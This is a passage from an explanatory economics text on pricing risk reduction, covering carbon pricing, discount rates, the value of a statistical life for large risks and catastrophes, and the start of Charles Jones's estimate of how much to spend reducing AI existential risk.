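In February 2026, the EPA repealed its 2009 endangerment finding on greenhouse gases. An endangerment finding is the agency's formal judgment that a pollutant threatens public health or welfare, and it obliges the agency to regulate that pollutant (Congressional Research Service, *Clean Air Act*). The 2009 finding had supported federal limits on emissions from vehicles, power plants and factories (Tandon, Keating and colleagues, 2026, *What does Trump's repeal of US 'endangerment finding' mean for climate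 action?*). The EPA repealed all its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles at the same time. It estimated the savings at more than $1.3 trillion (EPA, 2026) but did not estimate the costs to health and the environment (Harvard EELP, 2026, *Environmental Justice Tracker*).

In 2024, the EPA projected that its newest standards for cars and trucks, which it has since repealed, would avoid about 8 billion tonnes of emissions by 2055. If the standards would have cost $1.3 trillion, that is roughly $160 per tonne, still below $190. Subtracting drivers' fuel savings would lower the figure further. The EPA justified the repeal by arguing that the Clean Air Act gave it no authority to set the standards at any price, so the repeal doesn't show that officials found $160 too expensive. The appeals court hearing the legal challenge had not yet scheduled written arguments in mid-August, according to Watts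 Up With That?'s *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on a blog that opposes most climate policy.

### Stern, Nordhaus and the discount rate

A tonne of carbon dioxide emitted today will still be warming the planet in a hundred years, so the discount rate matters even more here than it did for the dams. The best-known dispute about it is between Nordhaus and Nicholas Stern, who led a review of climate economics for the British government in 2006. Both used a formula named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

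discount rate = pure time preference + (*η* × growth in income per person).

Pure time preference is how much less a person's welfare counts only because they live later. The second term reflects the expectation that future people will be richer and so will miss a lost dollar less. A dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich when *η* is 1, and a quarter as much when *η* is 2.

| | Stern | Nordhaus |
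|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| *η* | 1 | 2 |
| Growth in income per person | 1.3% | 2% |
| Discount rate | 1.4% | 5.5% |
| Value today of $1 million of harm in 100 years | $249,000 | $4,700 |

The same harm therefore counts about fifty times as much for Stern as for Nordhaus. Stern concluded that unchecked warming would be as bad as losing at least 5 percent of world income every year, and perhaps 20 percent, while avoiding the worst of it would cost about 1 percent. Nordhaus recommended a low carbon tax that rose over time. Most of their disagreement was about how to weigh the future rather than about the climate. When Nordhaus put Stern's near-zero time preference into his own model, the best tax for 2015 rose from about $10 to about $100 per tonne of carbon dioxide.

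Stern argued that a person's date of birth is no reason to count their welfare for less. He kept the 0.1 percent only to allow for the chance that humanity dies out before the harm occurs. Nordhaus answered that the discount rate should match the returns people earn on investments. If other investments return 5.5 percent, a society that cuts emissions for a return of 1.4 percent leaves its descendants poorer than it could have. This is a good argument about lost output, provided that someone makes the other investments and leaves the proceeds to the people warming harms. It is weaker for deaths, since money in 2100 cannot compensate someone killed by a heat wave.

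The gap has since narrowed. The EPA based its 2 percent discount rate on market interest rates, as Nordhaus recommended, but that rate is much closer to Stern's than to his.

Uncertainty about future interest rates also favors a lower discount rate for distant harm. Suppose the right rate for the next century is equally likely to be 1 percent or 5 percent. A dollar of harm in 100 years is worth 37 cents today in the first case and less than 1 cent in the second, or 19 cents on average. A single rate of about 1.7 percent, well below the 3 percent midpoint, gives the same value. The EPA builds this effect into its estimates, so the rate it applies falls as the harm becomes more distant.

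### What governments and companies pay per tonne

A carbon tax gives companies a reason to make every emissions reduction that costs less than the tax. In a permit market, the government issues a limited number of permits, and companies have a similar reason to make reductions that cost less than a permit, because they can then sell a permit or avoid buying one. The carbon price is therefore roughly the cost of the most expensive reductions it causes, and the average reduction costs less.

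Carbon prices cover just over 29 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2026 and average nearly $21 per tonne, according to the World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026). Averaged over all emissions, the price is about $6 per tonne. Prices have doubled in a decade. In 2010, carbon prices covered only 7 percent of carbon dioxide emissions, according to Our World in Data's *How much are people across the world paying for their carbon emissions*.

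Governments raised more than $107 billion from carbon prices in 2025, but this revenue is a transfer from companies to governments, not the cost of reducing emissions. For a rough estimate of that cost, suppose carbon prices have lowered the emissions they cover by a tenth. The world emits around 53 billion tonnes a year, and carbon prices cover only some of this, so the reduction would be about 1.7 billion tonnes. If avoiding each tonne cost between nothing and $21, or about $10.50 on average, the total would be about $18 billion a year, less than 0.02 percent of world GDP.

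Other policies can cost far more per tonne. In 2018 the economists Kenneth Gillingham and James Stock collected estimates for American policies. Subsidies for wind power cost between $2 and $260 per tonne, depending on the study. "Cash for Clunkers", a 2009 program that paid people to scrap old cars, cost $270 to $420, and subsidies for solar panels cost $140 to $2,100. The solar figures count only the immediate reduction in emissions. The subsidies also helped manufacturers learn to make panels more cheaply, which cut emissions in other countries, so the true cost per tonne was probably much lower. Some of these programs also had other aims; Congress passed Cash for Clunkers, for example, mainly to help car makers in a recession.

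### Europe's carbon market in 2026

The European Union's carbon market covers power stations and heavy industry. Its permits traded mostly between €60 and €90 per tonne from 2022 to 2025, several times the world average. During 2026 European governments have been trying to limit what industry pays. In July the European Commission proposed letting companies receive free permits for longer and use international carbon credits from 2036 (CNA, *EU reforms carbon market under pressure from industry*, 2026). Neder (2026) objects that the changes make the system less ambitious, in *EU ETS amendments*, a position paper from the campaign group Sandbag.

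Two provisional deals followed. The first, in October, raises the reserve level above which officials can cancel surplus permits from 400 million to 700 million (The Brussels Times, *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool*, 2026). More permits will remain, and companies may use some of them later. The second, in November, gives energy-intensive industries about 121 million free permits by 2030 (The Brussels Times, *EU strikes carbon deal giving energy-intensive sectors millions in free allowances*, 2026). At €70 each, these would be worth about €8.5 billion. Most of that is a transfer, since a company that cuts its emissions can usually sell the permits it no longer needs.

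A second European carbon market, for road transport and buildings, is due to start in 2028. If its price rises above €45 per tonne in 2020 prices, a reserve will release extra permits, and ministers have raised the number it can release from 20 million to 40 million (The Brussels Times' *EU reshapes carbon market rules with stricter controls ahead of 2028 launch* (2026)). The €45 threshold is the closest European governments have come to stating the most they want drivers and households to pay per tonne, although the extra permits may be too few to keep the price at that level.

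In the continuing negotiations, a compromise leaked in mid-November would protect industry from rising carbon costs, and environmental groups warn that it could undermine the EU's 2040 climate target, according to Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026). A week later, eight governments opposed any further delay to the expanded market, partly because this would prolong Europe's dependence on imported fuel (Euronews' *Eight EU countries draw battle lines over future of carbon market* (2026)). Some of what Europe pays per tonne therefore buys energy security, so reducing climate risk costs less than the permit price.

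### The income lost in meeting a temperature target

To estimate the cost of a target, economists run a model of the world economy twice, once with existing policies and once with the cheapest set of changes that meets the target. The difference in GDP is the cost. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gave these ranges in 2022:

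| Target | GDP lost in 2050 | Reduction in yearly growth, 2020–2050 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C, with little or no overshoot | 2.6–4.2% | 0.09–0.14 points |
| 2°C, with more than a 67% chance | 1.3–2.7% | 0.04–0.09 points |
| 2°C, with more than a 50% chance | 0.8–2.1% | 0.03–0.07 points |
| 2.5°C, with more than a 50% chance | 0.5–1.2% | 0.02–0.04 points |

The two columns describe the same loss. Under the stricter targets, it is similar to the loss in the earlier example of annual growth being 0.1 percentage points lower for thirty years. World GDP at least doubles between 2020 and 2050 in all these scenarios, which requires growth of about 2.3 percent a year. At that rate, a loss of 1.3 to 2.7 percent means the world reaches its 2050 income seven to fourteen months late.

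If the loss grows steadily until 2050, the yearly losses from meeting the 2°C target add up to 20 to 42 percent of one year's income, compared with 4 percent for the United States in 2020.

The table implies that raising the chance of staying below 2°C from just over 50 percent to just over 67 percent costs an extra 0.5 to 0.6 percent of GDP in 2050, or about 0.03 percent of GDP per percentage point. This estimate is accurate only to an order of magnitude, because each range covers many models and paths. It also doesn't measure the cost of avoiding a catastrophe, because going slightly above 2°C would not be one in itself.

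These estimates leave out the benefits of less warming and most side benefits. The IPCC found that the benefits of less warming exceed the costs of meeting the 2°C target unless climate damage is at the low end of the range or the discount rate is high. *Mitigation pathways compatible with long-term goals*, a chapter of the same assessment by Riahi, Schaeffer and colleagues, reports that the health gains from cleaner air can be as large as the whole cost of cutting emissions. However, the models assume that all countries cooperate from 2025 at the latest and choose cheap reductions first. Governments have done neither, and meeting the 2°C target through programs like Cash for Clunkers would cost far more.

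### Pledges compared with payments

In the 2°C scenarios, the last tonne avoided costs about $90 in 2030 and $210 in 2050, in 2015 dollars. For 1.5°C it costs about $220 and $630. The $90 is roughly $120 in 2025 dollars and would have to apply to almost all emissions, whereas the actual average is $21 on less than a third of them. Carbon prices are not the only climate policy, but the emissions projections in the same chapter show a similar gap:

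| Basis for the projection | World emissions in 2030, billion tonnes |
|---|---|
| Policies in force at the end of 2020 | 54–61 |
| Pledges made before the 2021 Glasgow summit | 47–57 |
| Cheapest path to 2°C with immediate action | 30–49 |

Governments had promised more than they had enacted, and their promises mostly fell short of the target they had agreed to. The 2°C target implies a willingness to give up 1 or 2 percent of GDP, but that willingness is still largely hypothetical because pledges cost nothing until governments act on them.

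Total investment in clean energy overstates what the world has paid to reduce warming. The International Energy Agency estimated that the world would invest about $2.2 trillion in clean energy in 2025, nearly 2 percent of GDP. Much of that would have happened without climate policy, because solar and wind are often the cheapest ways to generate electricity, and the investors expect to earn their money back. Governments can also cancel spending commitments more easily than they can shut down a finished power plant. In 2025, for example, Congress ended many of the American tax credits for clean energy years ahead of schedule.

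### From tonnes to lives

To compare climate policy with closing businesses or refitting reactors, we need to know how many tonnes of carbon dioxide cause one death. Bressler combined three large studies of temperature and mortality and estimated that, on a path to 4.1°C of warming by 2100, one million extra tonnes emitted in 2020 would cause 226 deaths by the end of the century, or one death for every 4,434 tonnes. The number of deaths rises from five in 2046 to 2050 to 40 in 2096 to 2100, because each further degree of warming kills more people than the one before.

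If a policy costs $50 per tonne, its cost per life saved is therefore

4,434 × $50 ≈ $220,000.

At $190 per tonne, the cost per life saved is about $840,000. Hardly anyone pays $190, which is the EPA's estimate of the harm each tonne does. The $840,000 is the most a government should pay per life if it accepts that estimate and counts no benefit except preventing these deaths.

The path to 4.1°C of warming now looks too pessimistic. Riahi and colleagues estimate that policies in force at the end of 2020 would lead to between 2.2°C and 3.5°C. On a path to 2.4°C, Bressler found one death for every 9,318 tonnes of CO2 emitted, so saving a life by cutting emissions would cost roughly twice as much as on the 4.1°C path.

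| Price per tonne | Cost per life saved, 4.1°C path | Cost per life saved, 2.4°C path |
|---|---|---|
| $21, average carbon price in 2026 | $93,000 | $196,000 |
| $50 | $220,000 | $470,000 |
| $90, last tonne in 2030 on a path to 2°C | $400,000 | $840,000 |
| $190, EPA's estimate of harm | $840,000 | $1.8 million |

The death estimates are very uncertain. In Bressler's low case, extra emissions save lives because fewer people die of cold. One of the three studies was an early version of *Valuing the Global Mortality Consequences of Climate Change Accounting for Adaptation Costs and Benefits* (2022), by Tamma Carleton and colleagues, who used death records from 40 countries and allowed for people adapting to heat as they grow richer. The published version values the deaths from one tonne at $36.60 if emissions are high and $17.10 if they are moderate, but in both cases the middle half of the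 estimates includes values below zero.

If one death results from every 4,434 tonnes, $36.60 per tonne comes to $162,000 per death. This figure is low mostly because Carleton and colleagues counted the years of life lost, which lowers the value of deaths among the old, and gave a year of life a lower value in poorer regions. Bressler reports that in the 2019 version of their study, valuing every death equally at a world average raised the estimate from about $38 per tonne to $149. At 4,434 tonnes per death, that is about $660,000 per death.

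Parncutt (2019), in *The Human Cost of Anthropogenic Global Warming*, suggested one death for every 1,000 tonnes of carbon, or about 3,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. This adds little support to Bressler's figure, though the two look close, because Parncutt included deaths from hunger, disease and violence and gave only an order of magnitude. His range of 300 million to 3 billion deaths implies one death for every 1,200 to 12,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, approximately.

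### Why the price per life is so low

All of these prices are far below the $14.1 million that US health officials use for an American life. Most of the gap arises because the victims are, on average, poorer than Americans and will die decades from now. Suppose the value of a statistical life (VSL) is $10 million for an American today. World income per person is less than a fifth of the American level, so if the VSL is proportional to income, the world average is about $1.9 million. If incomes double over the next 60 years, it rises to about $3.8 million. Discounted at 2 percent a year for 60 years, preventing a death then is worth about $1.2 million today, which is not far above the $840,000 implied by the EPA's estimate.

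Governments pay even less than that because most of the people they save live in other countries. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's population, so if the victims were spread evenly across the world, a policy costing $220,000 per life would cost $5.5 million per American life saved. Those Americans would die about 60 years from now, so at a discount rate of 2 percent, this is equivalent to paying $18 million per life saved today. The cost per American life would be higher still because heat will kill more people in hot, poor countries than in the United States. A government that cared only about its own citizens would therefore find $50 per tonne expensive. Low carbon prices are weak evidence about how much governments value safety, because they mainly show how little governments will pay to protect foreigners and people who can't yet vote.

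Leaving out other benefits, by contrast, makes the cost per life saved look too high. Avoiding a tonne of emissions also protects crops and property, and it often reduces soot, which kills people sooner than warming does and nearer the source. If these benefits are worth $30 per tonne, a policy that costs $50 per tonne has a net cost of $20 per tonne, or $89,000 per life saved. If they are worth more than $50, they exceed the policy's cost even without counting deaths from heat. Bressler's count also leaves out deaths from flooding, famine and war.

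### The small chance of extreme warming

These prices are based on a slow increase in ordinary deaths from warming. In a 2009 paper, the economist Martin Weitzman argued that such calculations could miss most of what matters. The evidence on how much the planet will warm if carbon dioxide doubles rules out low values better than very high ones. From the studies available then, he estimated about a 5 percent chance that a doubling would cause more than 10°C of warming once slow feedbacks, such as methane escaping from thawing ground, had taken effect.

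Such outcomes dominate the sum if their harm grows faster than their probability falls. Suppose each extra degree of warming triples the harm. If each degree is also a tenth as likely as the last, it adds 0.3 times as much expected harm as the one before, and the total settles at about 1.4 times the first degree's contribution. If each degree is half as likely as the last, it adds 1.5 times as much as the one before, and the total grows without limit. In a fat-tailed distribution, each extra degree eventually reduces the probability by a smaller proportion than the one before, so harm that triples with every degree would always end up growing faster than the probability falls.

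Weitzman's dismal theorem shows that if the probability distribution of climate losses has a fat enough tail, and losing almost all income is almost infinitely bad, people should be willing to give up nearly everything they have today to reduce the risk. He did not recommend that. He thought analysts had to limit the worst possible loss, in effect by setting a value of a statistical life for civilization, and that the answer would then depend heavily on the limit, about which there is almost no evidence.

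Nordhaus replied that the infinite result depends on special assumptions, namely a very fat tail and harm that grows without limit as income approaches zero. People don't behave as if harm were unlimited, since they accept tiny risks of death for small conveniences. The same reasoning would also justify spending almost everything to prevent an asteroid impact, and money spent on preventing one catastrophe is not available for the others. When he tested extreme cases in his own model, he found a collapse only if warming was very sensitive to carbon dioxide, the damage was severe and governments did nothing for decades. He expected governments to notice the danger and act.

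Weitzman doubted that governments could act in time, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries and the oceans warm slowly. By the time the danger was obvious, much of the warming would be unavoidable.

Nordhaus's objection to Weitzman's infinite expected loss seems right, and later evidence has made extreme warming look less likely. In 2021 the IPCC estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would very likely cause between 2°C and 5°C of warming, not counting some of the slowest feedbacks. But Weitzman's point doesn't depend on an infinite loss. If current policies left a 5 percent chance of permanently losing half of world income, the expected loss would be 2.5 percent of income. Removing that chance would justify spending roughly what the 2°C target costs, even without counting ordinary damage. If the chance were 0.5 percent, removing it would justify only a tenth as much, and we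 can't tell from the historical record which probability is closer.

No government appears to have set a carbon price by Weitzman's method. The EPA's estimate of $190 per ton of carbon dioxide includes some extreme outcomes, because the agency averaged over thousands of possible futures and allowed for people's dislike of risk. It published the estimate alongside a 2023 rule on emissions from oil and gas facilities, so at least one adopted policy gave some weight to extreme outcomes. But disasters that the agency's damage models don't cover add nothing to the estimate.

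British climate policy comes closest to trading economic growth for a lower risk of catastrophe. In 2008 the Committee on Climate Change, which advises the British government, recommended a global emissions path with less than about a 1 percent chance of 4°C of warming by 2100. It calculated that Britain's share required cutting emissions by 80 percent by 2050, at an estimated cost of 1 to 2 percent of GDP in that year. Parliament made the target law. Officials later stopped using the social cost of carbon and instead valued each tonne at the price needed to meet the national target. In 2021 they put that price at about £240 for emissions in 2020. Companies and households pay much less than that on most of their emissions. Britain produced less than 2 percent of the world's carbon dioxide in 2008, so it could not have achieved the lower risk of 4°C by itself, however much it spent.

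## Adjusting the price when a risk is very large

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life (VSL) from small risks. Among the American occupations they study, mining has one of the highest annual risks of death, at about 2.5 in 10,000, according to the Cato Institute. At $10 million per life, avoiding that risk is worth $2,500 a year, which a worker could plausibly give up. But avoiding a 1 percent risk of death would be worth $100,000, more than most households earn in a year, and avoiding a 10 percent risk would be worth $1 million, which few people have.

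The same problem arises for a whole country. Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, point out that multiplying the value of a statistical life (VSL) by the US population gives about $3,000 trillion, almost four times the present value of everything the country will produce in the next forty years. The price per life therefore has to fall as the risk grows, and the value of a policy against a catastrophe depends heavily on how fast that price falls.

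### What one person would pay

Hammitt considers a person who may or may not survive the coming year. Money is useful to the person if they live, and it has some value if they die, because their heirs receive it. Economists call this usefulness utility. If *s* is the chance of surviving, the person's expected utility is

*s* × (utility of their money if alive) + (1 − *s*) × (utility of their money if dead).

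Spending on safety raises *s* but leaves less money. The VSL is the rate at which the person would just be willing to trade one for the other:

VSL = (utility if alive − utility if dead) ÷ (expected utility lost by spending one more dollar).

As the person buys more safety, they have less money left, so they would miss each further dollar more. Survival is also worth a little less to them, because they would have less to live on. Both effects lower the VSL. In the simplest version of the model, the VSL is proportional to the money left (an elasticity of 1), so someone who has spent half their money has half their original VSL. With an elasticity of 3, spending half the money would lower the VSL by seven-eighths.

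Hammitt applies the model to someone with $60,000, roughly the median income of an American household at the time. The person has a 99 percent chance of surviving the year and a VSL of $10 million.

| Cut in the risk of death | Most the person would pay | Average price per life | Average price with an elasticity of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $992 | $9.9 million | $9.8 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $9,210 | $9.2 million | $8.0 million |
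| 1 in 100 | $48,600 | $4.9 million | $3.1 million |

The averages don't show how steeply the price falls as the person spends their money. If they removed the 1 percent risk in ten equal steps, they would pay $9,210 for the first. By the last step, they would have only about $13,500 left and would pay about $2,050.

Hammitt finds even the $48,600 implausibly high. American households with similar incomes spend about $54,000 a year, including $18,600 on housing, $9,400 on transportation and $7,200 on food. Someone who paid $48,600 for safety would have $11,400 left, which wouldn't cover housing. Raising the elasticity to 3, at the high end of existing estimates, lowers the payment only to $31,100. Reducing it to $15,900 requires an elasticity of 10, far above those estimates.

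One possible explanation is that people divide their income into mental budgets and are reluctant to move money between them. Someone who would never spend more than 20 percent of their income on safety would pay at most $12,000 to remove the 1 percent risk, or $1.2 million per life.

It's also possible that the model is right and people would spend nearly everything to survive. In one survey that Hammitt cites, respondents imagined having a fatal disease and chose between treatments. On average, they valued an extra chance of being cured five times as much as an equal extra chance of avoiding bankruptcy. But this is weak evidence about a healthy person who faces a 1 percent risk. Someone who will probably die soon has little reason to save money, and the model allows for this. If the person in the example had only a 50 percent chance of surviving the year, they would pay for a very small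 cut in risk at a rate of almost $20 million per life.

The Cato Institute used Hammitt's results to argue for valuing each life at about $5 million in the COVID-19 pandemic, because the virus killed up to 1 percent of the people it infected. That adjustment is probably too large for the average American, who might never have caught the virus. In Greenstone and Nigam's projection, which Cato used, social distancing saved about 0.5 percent of the population. For a risk of that size, Hammitt's formula gives about $6.6 million per life. For older people, whose risk was much higher than average, $5 million may be closer to the right value.

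### What a whole population would give up

Hall, Jones and Klenow (2020), in *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths*, asked what share of one year's consumption everyone would give up to avoid all deaths from COVID-19. Suppose the virus would kill a share *d* of the population, each victim would otherwise have lived *L* more years, and a year of life is worth *v* times a year's consumption. The expected loss per person, in years of consumption, is *d* × *v* × *L*.

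They based *v* on the EPA's VSL of $7.4 million in 2006 dollars. Spread over the 40 years that a middle-aged person has left, this is $185,000 per year of life, about six times average consumption. They estimated that victims would have lived another 14.5 years. With the death rate of 0.81 percent from the early Imperial College projection, the loss is

0.0081 × 6 × 14.5 = 0.705, or 70.5 percent of a year's consumption.

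This would be the answer if people missed every dollar equally. Hall and colleagues instead used an *η* of 2, as Nordhaus did in the Ramsey formula, so a dollar matters four times as much to someone with half the consumption. Utility is then a constant minus 1 ÷ consumption. If normal consumption is 1 and people give up a share *a*, the most they would accept satisfies

1 ÷ (1 − *a*) − 1 = *d* × *v* × *L*.

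The left side is the utility people lose by consuming less for a year, and the right side is the utility lost through the deaths. Solving for *a* gives

*a* = (*d* × *v* × *L*) ÷ (1 + *d* × *v* × *L*) = 0.705 ÷ 1.705 = 41 percent.

At a death rate of 0.44 percent, which fits an early study of infections in Indiana, the answer is 28 percent. Valuing a year of life at five or seven years' consumption instead of six changes the 41 percent answer to 37 or 45 percent, respectively.

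These figures are calculated maximums that nobody actually paid. The whole shortfall in US GDP in 2020 was only about 4 percent. The calculation could still be right, because a buyer who pays $4 for something may have been willing to pay $41, but the pandemic did not confirm the 41 percent figure.

The calculation implies a much lower price per life than the usual value of a statistical life (VSL). Giving up 41 percent of American consumption would cost $6.1 trillion and prevent 2.7 million deaths, or about $2.3 million per death. Hall and colleagues use a VSL of $10.8 million for a middle-aged person in 2020. Adjusting for the victims' ages lowers this to about $3.9 million, and the rest of the drop occurs because each additional dollar of lost consumption hurts more than the last. Jones later applied the same reasoning to AI.

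Much of the fall in price for large risks comes from assuming that people must pay within one year. Hall and colleagues note that a country could also cut investment, which would spread the loss over time. Replacing the 1 in the denominator with *T* extends their formula to people who pay the same share every year for *T* years. The table applies this extended formula to a hazard that kills people of all ages, who have 40 years left on average, without discounting or income growth.

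| Risk of death removed | Share given up for one year | Average price per life | Share given up each year for ten years | Average price per life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 19% | $8.7 million | 2.3% | $10.5 million |
| 1% | 71% | $3.2 million | 19% | $8.7 million |
| 10% | 96% | $0.4 million | 71% | $3.2 million |

For a 1 percent risk, the price per life is almost three times as high when people can pay over ten years as when they must pay in one. A one-year price is therefore too low for a policy whose costs arrive gradually. The 71 percent for a single year is close to the 81 percent that Hammitt's person would pay, but the agreement is weak support for either figure, because both calculations start from a VSL of about $10 million and extend it in similar ways, without data on anyone buying that much safety.

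### Age and lost income

The result depends heavily on the victims' ages. If COVID-19 had killed the same number of people at random, so that each lost 40 years of life instead of 14.5, the 41 percent would rise to 66 percent. In the original calculation, the median victim was about 75, but deaths among people under 65 accounted for 23 of the 41 percentage points.

Other evidence on age is mixed. In theoretical models that Hammitt collected, the VSL at 40 is roughly two to twelve times the VSL at 75. Surveys find a smaller difference. Of 26 survey estimates in one review, 14 showed a lower VSL from age 65, usually by 20 to 35 percent, and 12 showed no clear difference or a higher VSL. Older people have fewer years to gain, but they also have fewer years to save for, so they may be more willing to spend money on reducing their risk. A modest age discount seems reasonable for a hazard that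 mainly kills old people but is unnecessary for a catastrophe that kills people of all ages.

A permanent loss of income also lowers the VSL, but Hammitt thinks a temporary loss should matter much less for public policy, partly because governments can borrow and spread the cost over later years. Better prospects raise the VSL. If people expect a vaccine soon, for example, surviving the current year is worth more to them.

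### Dread, ambiguity and mass deaths

People often pay more to avoid hazards they dread, especially those they did not choose and cannot control. Hammitt reviews studies in which the value of preventing a cancer death is one to three times that of preventing a road death. Jones-Lee and Loomes found that people valued preventing a subway death 1.5 times as much as preventing a road death. Their respondents cared about passengers' lack of control, but the possibility of many people dying in one accident made no difference.

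The closest evidence to a pandemic comes from Taiwan, where researchers asked roughly 1,500 people during the SARS epidemic in spring 2003 what they would pay for a hypothetical vaccine. The answers implied a VSL of $3 million to $12 million. A survey two years earlier about fatal lung disease and lung cancer from air pollution had implied only $1.5 million to $2.2 million. Some of the difference may be an artifact, because people did not pay proportionally more for larger cuts in risk, which makes the VSL for the smallest cuts look very high. Hammitt also asks whether a higher value in the middle of an epidemic reflects considered judgment or panic, which can't be determined from the survey.

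New hazards are also ambiguous, meaning that their probability is not well known. Viscusi and colleagues asked people to compare two towns where pollution might give them a nerve disease. In one town, the risk was either 150 or 200 in a million, but respondents weren't told which. They treated this as equal to a known risk of 178 in a million, slightly above the average of 175. When the two possibilities were 110 and 240, they treated the risk as 191, or 9 percent above the average. The effect was much larger in another study, about living near a railroad that carried nuclear waste, where people demanded about 1.8 times as much compensation for an ambiguous risk as for a known one. But people who are unsure how large a danger is may not pay extra for protection if they are also unsure whether it works.

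To test whether people care more about deaths that happen together, researchers can ask them to choose between ten certain deaths and a 1 in 100 chance of 1,000 deaths. The expected number of deaths is ten in both cases, so someone who especially fears disasters should choose the certain deaths. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) reviewed studies of such preferences and found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it. Hammitt reports that in the 19 studies it reviewed, people almost always preferred the more catastrophic risk, perhaps because it seems fairer for everyone to share the same danger.

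So the surveys don't support adding a premium just because the deaths happen together. An analyst should separately estimate the harm to survivors from failing hospitals and power grids.

The evidence could support doubling the value of a statistical life to account for dread and ambiguity, though some studies suggest no adjustment. Doubling matters less when the risk is large, because people would already give up most of what they have to remove it. In Hall and colleagues' formula, doubling the value of a year of life raises the share of one year's consumption that people would give up to remove a 1 percent risk from 71 to 83 percent.

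### People who would live later

Suppose extinction would prevent 800 billion future lives, a hundred for each person alive today. A policy that lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 10,000 then saves, in expectation, 800,000 living people and 80 million future ones. At a worldwide average value of $2 million per life, saving the living people is worth $1.6 trillion. Counting future people equally adds $160 trillion, more than the world produces in a year.

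In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments cannot base policy on this reasoning, because it would require extreme sacrifices from people alive today for even tiny reductions in risk. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Governments could then add whatever their citizens would willingly pay for the sake of future generations.

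A government could also coherently treat extinction as especially bad without accepting unlimited costs to prevent it, but that position doesn't tell officials how much more to pay. Asking what citizens would contribute at least gives a number, although the low carbon prices most governments have chosen suggest the real contribution would be small.

There is also no agreed value for a life that never begins. Martin and Pindyck note that economists and philosophers disagree about whether a larger population is better at all. How much to adjust the price for future generations is therefore mostly an ethical choice, and this adjustment can outweigh all the others.

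### Why catastrophes cannot be valued one at a time

Even a correct value for preventing one catastrophe can mislead a government that faces several. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) gives a simple example of a society that faces two. Unless prevented, each is certain to halve the society's consumption at a later date, and both together would cut it to a quarter of its normal level. The society can prevent either one by giving up a share of its consumption now and later. Its welfare in each period is −1 ÷ consumption, so a total closer to zero is better.

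If the society does nothing, its welfare is −(1 + 4) = −5. Preventing one catastrophe for free would raise this to −(1 + 2) = −3. Giving up 40 percent of consumption would bring welfare back to −3 ÷ 0.6 = −5, so the society would give up at most 40 percent to prevent either catastrophe alone. Preventing both for free would raise welfare to −2, and giving up 60 percent would bring it back to −5. The society would therefore give up at most 60 percent to prevent both, less than the 80 percent obtained by adding the two separate limits.

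Now suppose that preventing each catastrophe costs 35 percent of consumption. Each looks worthwhile by itself, because 35 is less than 40.

| Choice | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

The society does best by preventing only one catastrophe, and it doesn't matter which. After paying for that, it is too poor for preventing the second to be worth another 35 percent.

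The other catastrophe also raises the price before the society has paid anything. The society would pay up to 40 percent to prevent one catastrophe when both threaten, but at most 33 percent if it were the only one. The threat of the second makes the future poorer, and a poorer society suffers more from any further loss.

Preventing catastrophes in order, starting with the one most worth preventing, doesn't solve the problem. In another of their examples, preventing one catastrophe is worth half of consumption and costs a third. Preventing either of two others is worth three-eighths of consumption and costs a fifth. If the society could prevent only one, it should choose the first, but the best plan is to prevent the other two and accept the risk of the first.

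Martin and Pindyck tried the method on seven real dangers, including a severe pandemic, nuclear terrorism and a climate catastrophe, using numbers that they describe as speculative. The values of preventing each danger separately add up to about 46 percent of consumption, but preventing all seven together is worth only 34 percent. Preventing each one passes a cost-benefit test on its own, but the society should prevent only five and leave out earthquakes and the climate catastrophe. If people are more averse to large losses, with an *η* of 4 instead of 2, it should prevent the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. The list is too sensitive to *η* to guide policy, but it shows how much the value of preventing one catastrophe can depend on the others. This dependence is negligible only when the dangers and the costs of preventing them are, in total, small compared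 with the economy.

Their 2019 paper adds deaths to the model. It considers pandemics that arrive once every fifty years on average and kill about 4 percent of the population, roughly the share that the 1918 flu killed. People would give up about 10 percent of their consumption every year to remove this risk, whereas Hall and colleagues' 41 percent is for a single year. Without the separate risk of severe recessions, they would give up at most about 6 percent. Lowering the value of a life from seven times lifetime consumption to three cuts the payment roughly in half. Even the halved payment would far exceed what the United States was spending. Five percent of American consumption in 2018 was roughly $700 billion, while the entire budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was about $8 billion.

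## Applying the past prices to a delay of AI

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) is the most developed attempt to apply the price of an earlier policy to AI. Jones starts with the pandemic, in which the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3 percent. Many experts think advanced AI is at least that dangerous. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of the risk to humanity's survival was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Spending a similar share of income on AI safety could therefore be worthwhile.

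### Jones's formula and its units

To get beyond the analogy, Jones derives a formula for the best share of income to spend:

spending ÷ remaining consumption = (effectiveness of spending) × (risk) × (value of life).

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, and he considers 0.01 a cautious figure. He sets the risk at 1 percent. The value of life is $10 million divided by yearly consumption of $56,000 per person, or about 180. Multiplying the three gives

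0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8 percent of GDP.

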